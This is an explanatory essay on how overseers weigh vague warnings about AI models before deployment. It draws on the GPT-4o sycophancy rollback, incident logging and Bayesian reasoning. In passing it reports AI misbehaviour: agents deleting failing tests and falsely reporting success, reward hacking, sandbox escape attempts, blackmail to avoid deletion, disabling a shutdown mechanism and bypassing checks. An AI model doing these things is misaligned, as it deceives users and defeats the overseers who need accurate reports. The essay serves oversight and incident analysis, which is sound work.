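# Weighing vague, unverifiable warnings about an AI system in deployment decisions

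## What counts as a vague warning, and the decisions it bears on

A vague warning is a report that an AI system may be untrustworthy, without the detail or evidence needed to check it. For example, a tester feels uneasy about a new model, or an employee tells a journalist that the company's next system frightens people inside. Such reports reach the people who can release, restrict or withdraw a model: a developer's safety board, an organisation that deploys someone else's model, or a regulator. Here, "overseer" means any of them, and "restriction" means any limit they put on a model's use, from closer monitoring to full withdrawal. Overseers often have to decide before anyone knows whether the warning is true, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. People in medicine, aviation and engineering have faced the same problem for decades, and much of the useful thinking about it comes from those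 fields and from probability theory.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a fairly clear case of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Before launch, the company ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off.

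OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to withhold the update despite the good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised that qualitative signals could block future launches even when A/B tests look good.

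The numbers looked healthy because OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured sycophancy. The A/B test was arguably worse than uninformative, because a test of what users like cannot easily detect a fault that consists of pleasing them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimated that hundreds of signals are available before such a release and argued that researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut checks. With that many scores, it is easy to assume they cover everything. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the scores overrule the vibe checks.

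Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report from interviews with employees that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps both accounts are right, and a fairly precise complaint had become "it feels off" by the time it reached the people approving the launch.

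In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had voiced, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). This decision was easier than the one in 2025 because the researchers had measurements. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised scope and one about reporting its own actions. The 2025 testers had only an impression, which every score contradicted.

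### Where vague warnings come from

A tester's unease, as with GPT-4o, comes from someone who knows the system well and can compare it with earlier versions but cannot say what has changed. Users' anecdotes come from far more people, who know less about the system. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Some said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and Fortune (2026) quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD calling the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that such complaints recur across the industry, so a developer has some reason to discount a new batch.

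This batch of complaints was correct. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, an instruction to write more briefly, and a bug. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback.

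The bug also illustrates the kind of incident that nobody can repeat. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. After that, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. An engineer who opened a fresh session to check a user's correct report that the tool had become forgetful would have seen nothing wrong. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic helped hide the bug, and staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

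Some warnings come from monitoring software, which raises an alert when a model does something on a list of suspicious acts, such as trying to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. The alert usually comes with a time and a log, but these often don't show whether the act is evidence of how far people can trust the model in ordinary use. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were sorting through large numbers of such events, some from real use and some from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The incidents varied in severity, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where escape was the only way to complete the task. Developers do hundreds of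 thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of odd behaviour produces more alerts than people can read closely.

The last kind of vague warning is an insider's alarm. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Nobody knows an anonymous source's name, whereas the recipient of a confidential source's warning knows the name and keeps it private. A journalist can ask a confidential source follow-up questions and judge how much that person could have seen. A regulator who reads the published story can do neither, so the same alarm is weaker evidence for the regulator.

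### Specific, checkable, serious

People fail to distinguish how specific a warning is, whether anyone can check it, and how bad the consequences would be if it were true.

A warning can be specific and still impossible to check. Suppose a tester reports that at ten past three on Tuesday an agent deleted a failing test and then announced that all tests had passed, but nobody recorded the session and someone has since wiped the machine. Nothing remains to check the report against, so despite its detail it counts as a vague warning in the sense defined above. "It feels off" has almost no detail, but it could be checked, because the GPT-4o testers had the model and anyone could have given the same hundred prompts to the old and new versions and compared the answers. Whether a warning can be checked also depends on who is doing it and when. A developer can search logs that a regulator has never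 seen, but may have deleted them by next month.

Adding details to a story makes it sound more convincing but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to be true. Details are useful because they give people a better chance of disproving or confirming the story.

Seriousness is also a separate question. The GPT-4o testers' complaint about tone sounded like a matter of taste. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days and there is no good way to attribute those cases to it, but they give an idea of how much harm a chatbot's tone can do. The opposite mistake is to treat high stakes as evidence. A warning that a model might be too dangerous to release is about as serious as a warning gets. That seriousness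 can be a reason to act at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

### The decisions, and two ways of getting them wrong

In practice, an overseer has more options than the two OpenAI posed, which were to launch or withhold. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, sets out a range of restrictions for developers who keep control of a model by offering it through an online interface. The table combines these restrictions with the milder steps that come before them.

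| Decision | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Read the warning and close it |
| Investigate | Question the person who gave it, search the logs, try to make the behaviour happen again |
| Monitor more closely | Keep full logs and have someone review a sample of sessions |
| Delay, or release narrowly | Hold the launch for a week, or offer the model only to volunteers |
| Limit users or volume | Block some users, keep access for an approved list, cap the number of requests |
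| Limit abilities or uses | Filter outputs, remove tools, stop the model from setting its own sub-goals, bar it from high-stakes work |
| Go back | Return users to an earlier version |
| Withdraw | Take the model off the market, perhaps until an independent review approves its return |

Overseers can combine these options, and different overseers have different ones available. A hospital that rents a model cannot retrain it, but it can remove the model's access to patient records the same day. OpenAI could have kept the update with its small A/B group for another week while someone followed up on the testers' complaint. After the rollback, it proposed something similar, an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches.

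A rollback is only as safe as the version it restores. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was sycophantic too, according to chief executive Sam Altman's own description of the company's recent updates. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Every option in the table involves some loss of this kind, and choosing between them means weighing that loss against the risk.

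An overseer can go wrong in two ways. The first is to act on a false alarm, a warning about a problem that does not exist, and so do harm by withholding a useful model or taking away a tool that customers depend on. The second is a miss, a real problem that nobody reported, or that somebody reported but nobody acted on. The GPT-4o launch was a miss in which somebody reported the problem and nobody acted on it. An overseer who acts on weaker warnings will have fewer misses but will act on more false alarms. Better evidence is the main way to reduce both at once.

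One of the two errors is easier to see than the other. Everyone could see the April miss within three days. If OpenAI had withheld the update, no public backlash would have shown that the testers were right, and people inside the company might have regarded the decision as an overreaction to a matter of taste. Organisations that learn only from visible failures will get a biased view of how good their warnings are.

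### Prior, posterior and base rate

Two terms from probability help in discussing how far to believe a warning. Suppose that of every 100 drivers who tell a mechanic their car "sounds funny", 20 turn out to have a real fault. The base rate, which is how often claims of this kind prove true, is then 20%. When the next driver makes the same complaint, the mechanic's prior, which is the probability she gives to a fault before looking any further, should start near 20%. She might raise it if the car is very old.

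She takes the car for a drive and hears the noise. Suppose 15 of the 20 faulty cars make the noise on a test drive, and so do 8 of the 80 healthy ones, because of loose trim or a stone in a wheel. Then 15 of the 23 noisy cars have a fault, so the probability that hers does is now about 65%. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The share of faulty cars that make the noise, 75%, is a different figure because it doesn't account for how many healthy cars she sees. If the drive had been quiet, her posterior would be about 6.5%, much lower than before but not zero, because 5 of the 77 quiet cars have a fault. How far evidence moves the prior depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

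The mechanic knows her base rate because she has kept count. Overseers of AI models mostly lack that count, which makes it hard to learn from the GPT-4o case. Uneasy testers were right that time, but OpenAI's account leaves out how often testers had disliked an update that then turned out fine. Lambert remarks that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about one. He also quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, which is a claim about a base rate but comes without any figures.

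### A coding agent that "seemed to be hiding what it did"

In a hypothetical case, an organisation is testing a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software with little supervision. One tester, who kept no log, tells the overseer that in one session the agent "seemed to be hiding what it did".

A warning that an AI agent hid something is vague if it doesn't specify what the agent hid or from whom. The agent may have deleted a failing test and reported success, or it may have run a long command in the background and summarized it in one line, which can look furtive to someone watching the screen. Nobody can check the warning without more detail. If it is true, it is serious, because people who hand work to such an agent rely on its own account of what it has done.

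The tester's suspicion is plausible. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and did something to conceal it, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The catalogue can't give the chance that this tester is right, because METR collected incidents that someone had already found and described. A base rate would also need the sessions in which a tester suspected concealment and there was none. In none of the 44 cases did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one, but the overseer has no log of the session that worried the tester.

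## Recording a warning and making it specific

The evidence behind a vague warning can disappear before the overseer has decided whether to take the warning seriously. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic by default stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. An overseer who spends five weeks discussing whether a tester's unease deserves attention may have nothing left to examine. So it makes sense to write the warning down and save any related records before anyone judges whether it is true.

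### What to write down

The reporter's exact words should come first, in quotation marks, because people tend to drop hedges when they paraphrase. If the overseer's note reads "tester says agent concealed its actions", it omits the word "seemed" and adds a claim about intent. Paraphrasing can also make a warning vaguer, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

The record should then separate what the reporter saw from what the reporter inferred. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing schemes for reporting AI incidents, found them inconsistent and drafted a template. They ask reporters to describe what the system observably did or failed to do, to "avoid causal explanations", and to put suspected causes in a separate section at the end. A tester can observe that a command ran and that the agent's closing message did not mention it.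 "Hiding" is an explanation of that omission, so it belongs in the later section.

The reporter's confidence matters too. The template has boxes marked "known", "estimated" and "unknown" next to dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage, but none next to the description of the behaviour, where a vague warning most needs them. A labelling scheme used in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, could fill this gap. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it and can add their reasoning. Pittaras and McGregor designed the scheme, described in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, for outsiders, who seldom know the exact cause of an incident. An overseer listening to an uneasy tester is in much the same position. Two labels are crude, but a tester who can't tell whether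 she is 60% or 80% sure can usually say which of her statements she is certain of.

The remaining items are technical, and each one narrows down what could have happened:

- **Model version and time.** Developers change models without changing their names. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a time-stamped log of every model update, safety change and change of tool access, so that an investigator who knows when a session took place can look up what had just changed. The length of the session is worth noting as well, since the Claude Code bug appeared only after an hour's idleness.
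- **Prompt and context.** An instruction to "keep it short" could explain a suspiciously short summary. So could text the agent read along the way, such as a web page with hidden instructions in it.
- **Tools and permissions.** An agent that could not write to the tests folder did not tamper with the tests. An agent that could see only part of the terminal's output may never have received the error messages.
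- **Logs and files.** Investigators need the model's inputs, outputs and reasoning trace, which is the working text a model writes before it answers. They also need logs from the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user.

The exact wording of a prompt can matter more than a reporter would guess. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on finding out why models misbehave, describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1, under threat of deletion, used blackmail 86% of the time. When the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to analyse what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%. A tester who remembered the threat but forgot that instruction would give a very misleading account of the model.

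The same essay treats a full transcript and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum for replaying an incident, and even those may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. Sidhu and colleagues add that logs should be tamper-evident, meaning anyone can detect unauthorised changes. This seems especially important when the suspected agent can write to the disk that holds its logs. Full logs contain private material, but collecting less of it makes incidents harder to trace. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report while the developer keeps the complete ones for investigators. That seems right for a flagged session, because nobody can restore a deleted log.

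Very few reporters will have all this, and an overseer who insists on it will hear fewer warnings. Sidhu and colleagues want first reports to contain only what people can reasonably provide, with follow-up reports linked to them later. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Their template is still a little too detailed for a tester's hunch, because it requires entries for the harm done and who suffered it, which for many vague warnings would be "none known".

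Suppose the overseer interviews the tester of the coding agent the next morning. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "It seemed to be hiding what it did" | Known |
| Seen | The closing message said that all tests passed | Known: the tester is sure |
| Seen | A command involving the tests folder scrolled past, and the closing message left it out | Potential: she saw it for a second or two |
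| Inferred | The agent left the command out on purpose | Potential |
| Model version | The current test build, according to the deployment record | Known |
| Prompt | Fix a fault in how the program handles dates, then run the tests | Estimated: from memory |
| Tools and permissions | A terminal, with the right to change or delete any file in the project | Known |
| Time | The previous afternoon, in a short session | Estimated |
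| Logs and files | None: the test machine erased itself afterwards, and the developer stores nothing for this customer | Lost |

"Known" in the second row means only that the witness is certain, and the witness could still be wrong. The warning is still vague because nobody can check the two observations against anything, but it now describes something that somebody could look for in other sessions. The overseer can also switch on full logging the same day, which takes little effort, so that the next odd session will leave evidence.

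### Five explanations for one session

"Hiding" is one explanation of what the tester saw, and the overseer should write down the others before looking for more evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause. In one of them, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. The models had conflicting instructions, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

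The essay presents these ten cases to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate. Some of the innocent causes are also not very comforting. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive steps its users would not have approved, apparently because its drive to finish the task outweighed the risk.

At least five explanations fit the tester's account of the coding agent. One is reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

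| Explanation | What may have happened | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic concealment | The agent changed a failing test and kept quiet so that the tester would not find out | Omissions become more common when a reviewer would object, and come with other steps, such as clearing the command history |
| Reward hacking | The agent changed the test because its training had rewarded passing tests | Changed tests turn up mainly where an honest fix is hard, and the agent makes no effort to cover them up |
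| Ordinary mistake, confidently reported | The agent misread the test results or lost track of what it had run | Errors go in both directions, including reports of failures that never happened |
| Software fault | The scaffolding cut off the test results before they reached the model, or part of the closing message before it reached the tester | The scaffolding's logs show missing text, and a different model in the same scaffolding has the same problem |
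| Misreading by the user | The agent ran the tests in that folder, changed nothing and wrote a short summary | The test files are unchanged, and a second person reading the transcript finds nothing important missing |

The last two are the easiest to examine, because the overseer only has to compare files and logs and doesn't need a theory about the model. The overseer can't do this for the lost session but can do it for every session from now on. Checking these two first could avoid a wasted week of studying the agent's motives if the scaffolding is dropping the end of long messages.

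Ordinary mistakes can look like misconduct. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers gave models transcripts to review for reward hacking and asked whether a deployment should go ahead. They counted a recommendation to go ahead as misbehaviour if the transcripts contained reward hacking. The rates were high, but many of the models had often failed to read all the transcripts. Anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that the models were covering for one another.

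Concealment and reward hacking are harder to tell apart, since an agent can cheat on a test and then hide it. An investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests how to distinguish them. The researchers told the model to set up an automatic check for a certain kind of coding error and then save a file to the project. The project was already full of such errors, so the check blocked the file. The model was supposed to fix the errors first, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check.

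The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the same situation as somebody else's problem, but it never did. They then tested for a cover-up by letting the model choose how broad a later review of its work would be. If it was hiding its cheating, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but they never saw this.

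*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, which it defines as knowingly going against the user's intent. It adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong, because the model may have recognised the test or the choice of review may have confused it. The essay therefore recommends changing one's mind very little when an expected sign does not appear, unless there is good reason to think the test would have revealed it. A specific prediction that comes true is much stronger evidence. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same method, relies on independent experiments whose results agree, because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action.

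The agent's explanation of why it left the command out is worth recording, but only as one more thing the agent wrote, since it may not identify the main cause. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026) studied a model that often disclosed a company's surveillance work when asked to improve an email to investors. Removing the ethically troubling material cut the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, yet ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

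The list of five may also be incomplete. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, it found two recurring problems: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the model was working on the real internet. The second seems to fall between a mistake and misconduct. The overseer should keep a sixth row for "something else" and remember that two explanations can be true at once.

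### The criticism of anecdotes about deception

Some well-known research on AI deception has weaknesses similar to those of the tester's report. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compare these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers collected such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

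A famous story about GPT-4 has a similar flaw. The model reportedly deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, by posing as a blind person who needed help with a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher suggested. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess. The study counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might also just have played badly.

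They ask researchers who report an anecdote to say how often the behaviour occurred and to describe the circumstances clearly. They also want control conditions, a definition of what is being tested, and more caution with words that imply a mind. "Deception", for example, requires that the system gave false information while holding an accurate picture of the facts.

The request for controls is probably the most useful one for the coding agent. The tester noticed one missing command in a session that already bothered her, so someone should read a batch of sessions that raised no concerns. If the closing messages in those sessions also leave out most of the commands, the omission is just how the agent writes summaries.

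The overseer needs a question that people can answer by counting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a standard form that names who or what is at risk, the situation that exposes them, the event to count and the period. For the coding agent, the question might be: "Among sessions in which the agent runs the tests and at least one fails, in how many per month does the closing message report that all passed?" This leaves out motive, and two people reading the same logs should arrive at roughly the same number. Mengesha and colleagues treat declining to estimate as a legitimate finding when the evidence is too thin, and warn against reading missing data as an absence of harm, so the overseer should record that nobody has done this count yet.

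Numbers can also be misleading. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same model answers in several ways, changing which AI model judged them and how borderline scores were treated. The share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also audited a published test of deception whose makers had claimed 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to determine the truth.

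Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence by the claims each supports. Behavioural evidence establishes what a model does in a given setting. Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect, such as misleading users. Causal evidence establishes why the behaviour happens, and requires experiments that change one thing at a time and test other explanations. The tester has a single recollection, which is the weakest sort of behavioural evidence, but "hiding" is a causal claim. Gupta and colleagues think this mismatch is common in published research too.

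### Acting before anyone knows the motive

A behaviour can be dangerous whatever its cause. If the agent reports that all tests passed when some failed, the team will ship broken software to its customers whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. Gupta and colleagues accept this, and they hold that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model without involving any claim about intent.

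The right remedy depends on the model's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for user approval should be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs something more robust and more expensive. So an overseer can impose a restriction without knowing the motive, but will have trouble deciding when the restriction is safe to lift.

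Some people object that high standards of evidence are dangerous. Opponents of regulation called for more evidence on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent, and deception by AI may be even harder to measure. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think behavioural evidence alone can justify closer monitoring, a follow-up investigation and disclosure of the problem, but they criticise people who describe uncertain evidence as settled.

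Summerfield and colleagues are stricter. They reject the idea that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They think this attitude encourages groupthink. They compare a single incident to a tennis player's wrong call that a ball was out. Nobody can tell whether the player cheated or made a mistake without seeing whether it happens again. But they admit that models change every few months, and that running every possible control could delay a study until it had lost much of its impact.

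These criticisms apply mainly to what people conclude, and much less to what they decide to investigate. An overseer who refused to investigate without counts and control conditions would never get them, because they come from investigating. Repeated trials can show how often the behaviour occurs, and the new logs can help separate the five explanations. In the meantime, the entry on the coding agent could say that a tester is sure the closing message reported success, thinks it left out a command involving the tests folder, and suspects concealment, which is one of several possible explanations. The word "hiding" should appear only inside the quotation marks.

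## How far one vague report should change a belief

The overseer now has a careful record of the coding agent's odd session but cannot tell whether the agent hid anything. The new logs may help in a few weeks. Until then, the overseer must decide how much more to suspect the agent based only on the tester's impression. Probability theory has a simple, exact rule for this, and most of the difficulty is in finding the three numbers it requires.

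### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is therefore the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule fits on one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the overseer's prior and posterior written in this form. The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the report was equally likely either way, so the odds don't change. A ratio below 1 lowers them. A good reason not to start out certain that the claim is false is that the prior odds would then be zero, and no report could raise them.

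The claim about the coding agent is that it conceals steps from its user once in every 1,000 tasks. For simplicity, we assume that it never does so if the claim is false. Before the tester's report, the overseer gave the claim a probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The overseer also thinks that, over a whole test period, a tester would file a report like this one with probability 30% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 49, a probability of 5.8%.

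Suppose 20 of 1,000 test builds conceal steps and 980 do not. Testers complain about 6 of the 20 and 98 of the 980. Of those 104 complaints, 6 are right, or 5.8%. A complaint therefore almost triples the probability that a build conceals steps, from 2% to 5.8%, but the claim is still very probably false. If the tester had reported nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 1.6%.

The result depends heavily on how often testers complain about sound agents. Only this false-alarm rate changes in the table. The prior stays at 2%, and the chance of a report about a concealing agent stays at 30%.

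| Chance of a report if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Correct complaints per 1,000 builds | False alarms per 1,000 builds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 6 | 196 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 98 | 5.8% |
| 3% | 10 | 6 | 29 | 16.9% |

The tester is equally good at noticing a bad agent in all three rows. Her warning deserves more than five times as much belief in the bottom row as in the top one only because she rarely complains about good agents there. An overseer who asks only whether she would have said this if something were wrong leaves out the other half of the ratio, which is how likely she was to say it if nothing were wrong.

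### Why vagueness pulls the ratio towards one

Strategic concealment is only one of the five explanations for the odd session, but the tester could have said "it seemed to be hiding what it did" whichever was true. The 10% has to cover every way an agent that conceals nothing could still leave that impression. The more explanations a report fits, the closer the two probabilities are and the closer their ratio is to 1.

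A specific report would justify a larger change in belief. Suppose the tester had written that the agent deleted a particular failing test, that she had checked the folder before and after, and that the closing message said all tests had passed. Few testers would be in a position to write this even about an agent that conceals things, and hardly any would write it about one that conceals nothing. With illustrative probabilities of 3% and 0.1%, the ratio is 30 and the posterior is 38%. The detailed report is ten times less likely than the vague one if the claim is true, but a hundred times less likely if it is false.

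The ratio also depends on which claim the overseer is evaluating. The tester's words are fairly good evidence that the agent's closing messages leave things out, but much weaker evidence that it deliberately conceals things at a particular rate. People who disagree about how seriously to take a warning may trust the tester equally but be evaluating different claims.

Rare faults are also hard to witness. If an agent conceals something once in 1,000 tasks, a tester who watches 250 tasks has only a 22% chance of being present for even one concealment. If she notices every real case and also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm over those tasks, her total chance of filing a report is about 30%. This matches the numbers in the example, but it implies that she has a groundless suspicion only about once in 2,400 tasks, which seems optimistic for someone watching text scroll past. If she had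 one every 500 tasks, the ratio would be 1.5 at best. A ratio of 3 therefore probably overstates the strength of the warning as evidence.

How the report reached the overseer also matters. The 10% chance of a false alarm applies to one particular tester. If twenty testers tried a sound agent, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one would complain is 88%. An overseer who hears only that "somebody on the test team was uneasy" has therefore learned almost nothing. An overseer who also knows that the other nineteen noticed nothing has to combine that evidence with the complaint. Who the tester is can also change both probabilities.

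### Where the numbers can come from

The chance of a false alarm is probably the easiest of the three numbers to estimate, because most of the data comes from ordinary testing. An overseer could list earlier builds that turned out sound and count how many testers had complained about each. This requires a written record of complaints, because people tend to forget the ones about builds that later did well.

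The chance that a tester would notice a real problem is harder to estimate from past reports, because real problems are rarer and some stay hidden. To help estimate it, the overseer could give some testers an agent altered to occasionally conceal a step, give others the normal agent, tell nobody which is which, and count the complaints in each group. This would measure both halves of the ratio at once. But detecting a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks would take a lot of testing, and testers who know about such trials may become more suspicious of everything.

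The prior can come from earlier agents of the same kind. If one of the last 50 builds concealed its steps, 2% is a natural starting point, but one case in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%. The prior must also exclude the warning. The mechanic's 20% was the fault rate among cars whose drivers had complained, so multiplying by a ratio for the complaint would count it twice. The overseer's 2% is a figure for agents in general, before any warning about this one.

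Without counts, somebody has to guess. It helps to ask for the two halves of the ratio separately, starting with the "if false" half, because people who are worried about an agent don't usually think about it. It also helps to write the guesses down before the new logs arrive, because afterwards it is very easy to remember having expected whatever the logs contain.

### How often anecdotal drug reports turned out to be right

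Drug regulators have received unconfirmed warnings for decades, and researchers have studied what became of them. Typically, a patient falls ill after taking a new medicine, and the doctor writes to a journal suggesting that the medicine was the cause. The report may cover only that patient, with no one for comparison.

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, identified 52 reports in the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals that seemed to be the first alert to a reaction. Five were deliberate investigations and the other 47 were essentially anecdotes. Where a report left reasonable doubt, he searched textbooks, databases and the British health department's files for confirmation that had emerged in the following 18 years.

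He concluded that 35 of the 47 anecdotes (74%) were clearly correct. This is weaker evidence for believing anecdotes than it seems, because he found 28 of the 35 convincing from their own contents. Some described a reaction immediately after the dose or at the spot where the drug went in. In others, the reaction was predictable from the drug's known chemistry, or a doctor had given the drug again and seen the reaction return (rechallenge). One described five patients with the same very rare kidney syndrome, all of whom had taken a degraded batch of the same unusual kind.

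Only the remaining 19 reports, which had no such support, resemble a vague warning. Later evidence verified just seven of them (37%). Venning wrote that, at worst, about two-thirds of such anecdotes are false alarms, and he did not think they could be a logical basis for regulatory action. He wanted regulators to sort reports by features like rechallenge before relying on them.

The qualification "at worst" matters because nobody had shown that the other 12 were false. Eight concerned rare conditions that nobody had published on again in connection with the drug, so they could be false alarms or real but extremely rare reactions. The other four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss in women taking oral contraceptives. More anecdotes cannot settle those, because many women lose hair without taking any drug. One of the seven verified reports linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks.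 Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it took 13 years for controlled studies to bring general acceptance, so an overseer who dismissed the report after five years would have made a serious mistake.

One of the "correct" reports suggested that an antidepressant called phenoxypropazine damaged the liver. The drug came off the market for this reason, and after that nobody could check. Venning counted the report as convincing because chemically related drugs had the same effect. Acting on a warning can make it impossible to find out whether it was right, so an organisation that restricts every model it hears complaints about may never learn how many of those complaints were correct.

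Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 63 previously unknown reactions that doctors had reported in five journals in 1997. By 2003, nobody had evaluated 52 of the 63 suspicions (83%) in any further detail, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three cases. The share of warnings that were right could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 52 unevaluated suspicions were true, to 87%, if all of them were. The study is good evidence that people rarely follow up on anecdotes, but we can't infer much from it about how often anecdotes are true.

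Warnings spread despite this neglect. Loke and colleagues checked reference book entries for 48 drugs and found that the suspected reaction had later been added to 15 entries in one book and seven in another. Only one of the added reactions in each book had been confirmed, and readers would have had little way of telling which one.

Loke and colleagues called case reports "of limited value". The clinical pharmacologist Russmann (2006) replied, in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed*, that such reports are meant to generate signals and do so efficiently. Both seem right. A low-effort way of finding out where to look can be worth having even if most of its leads are wrong, as long as someone investigates them.

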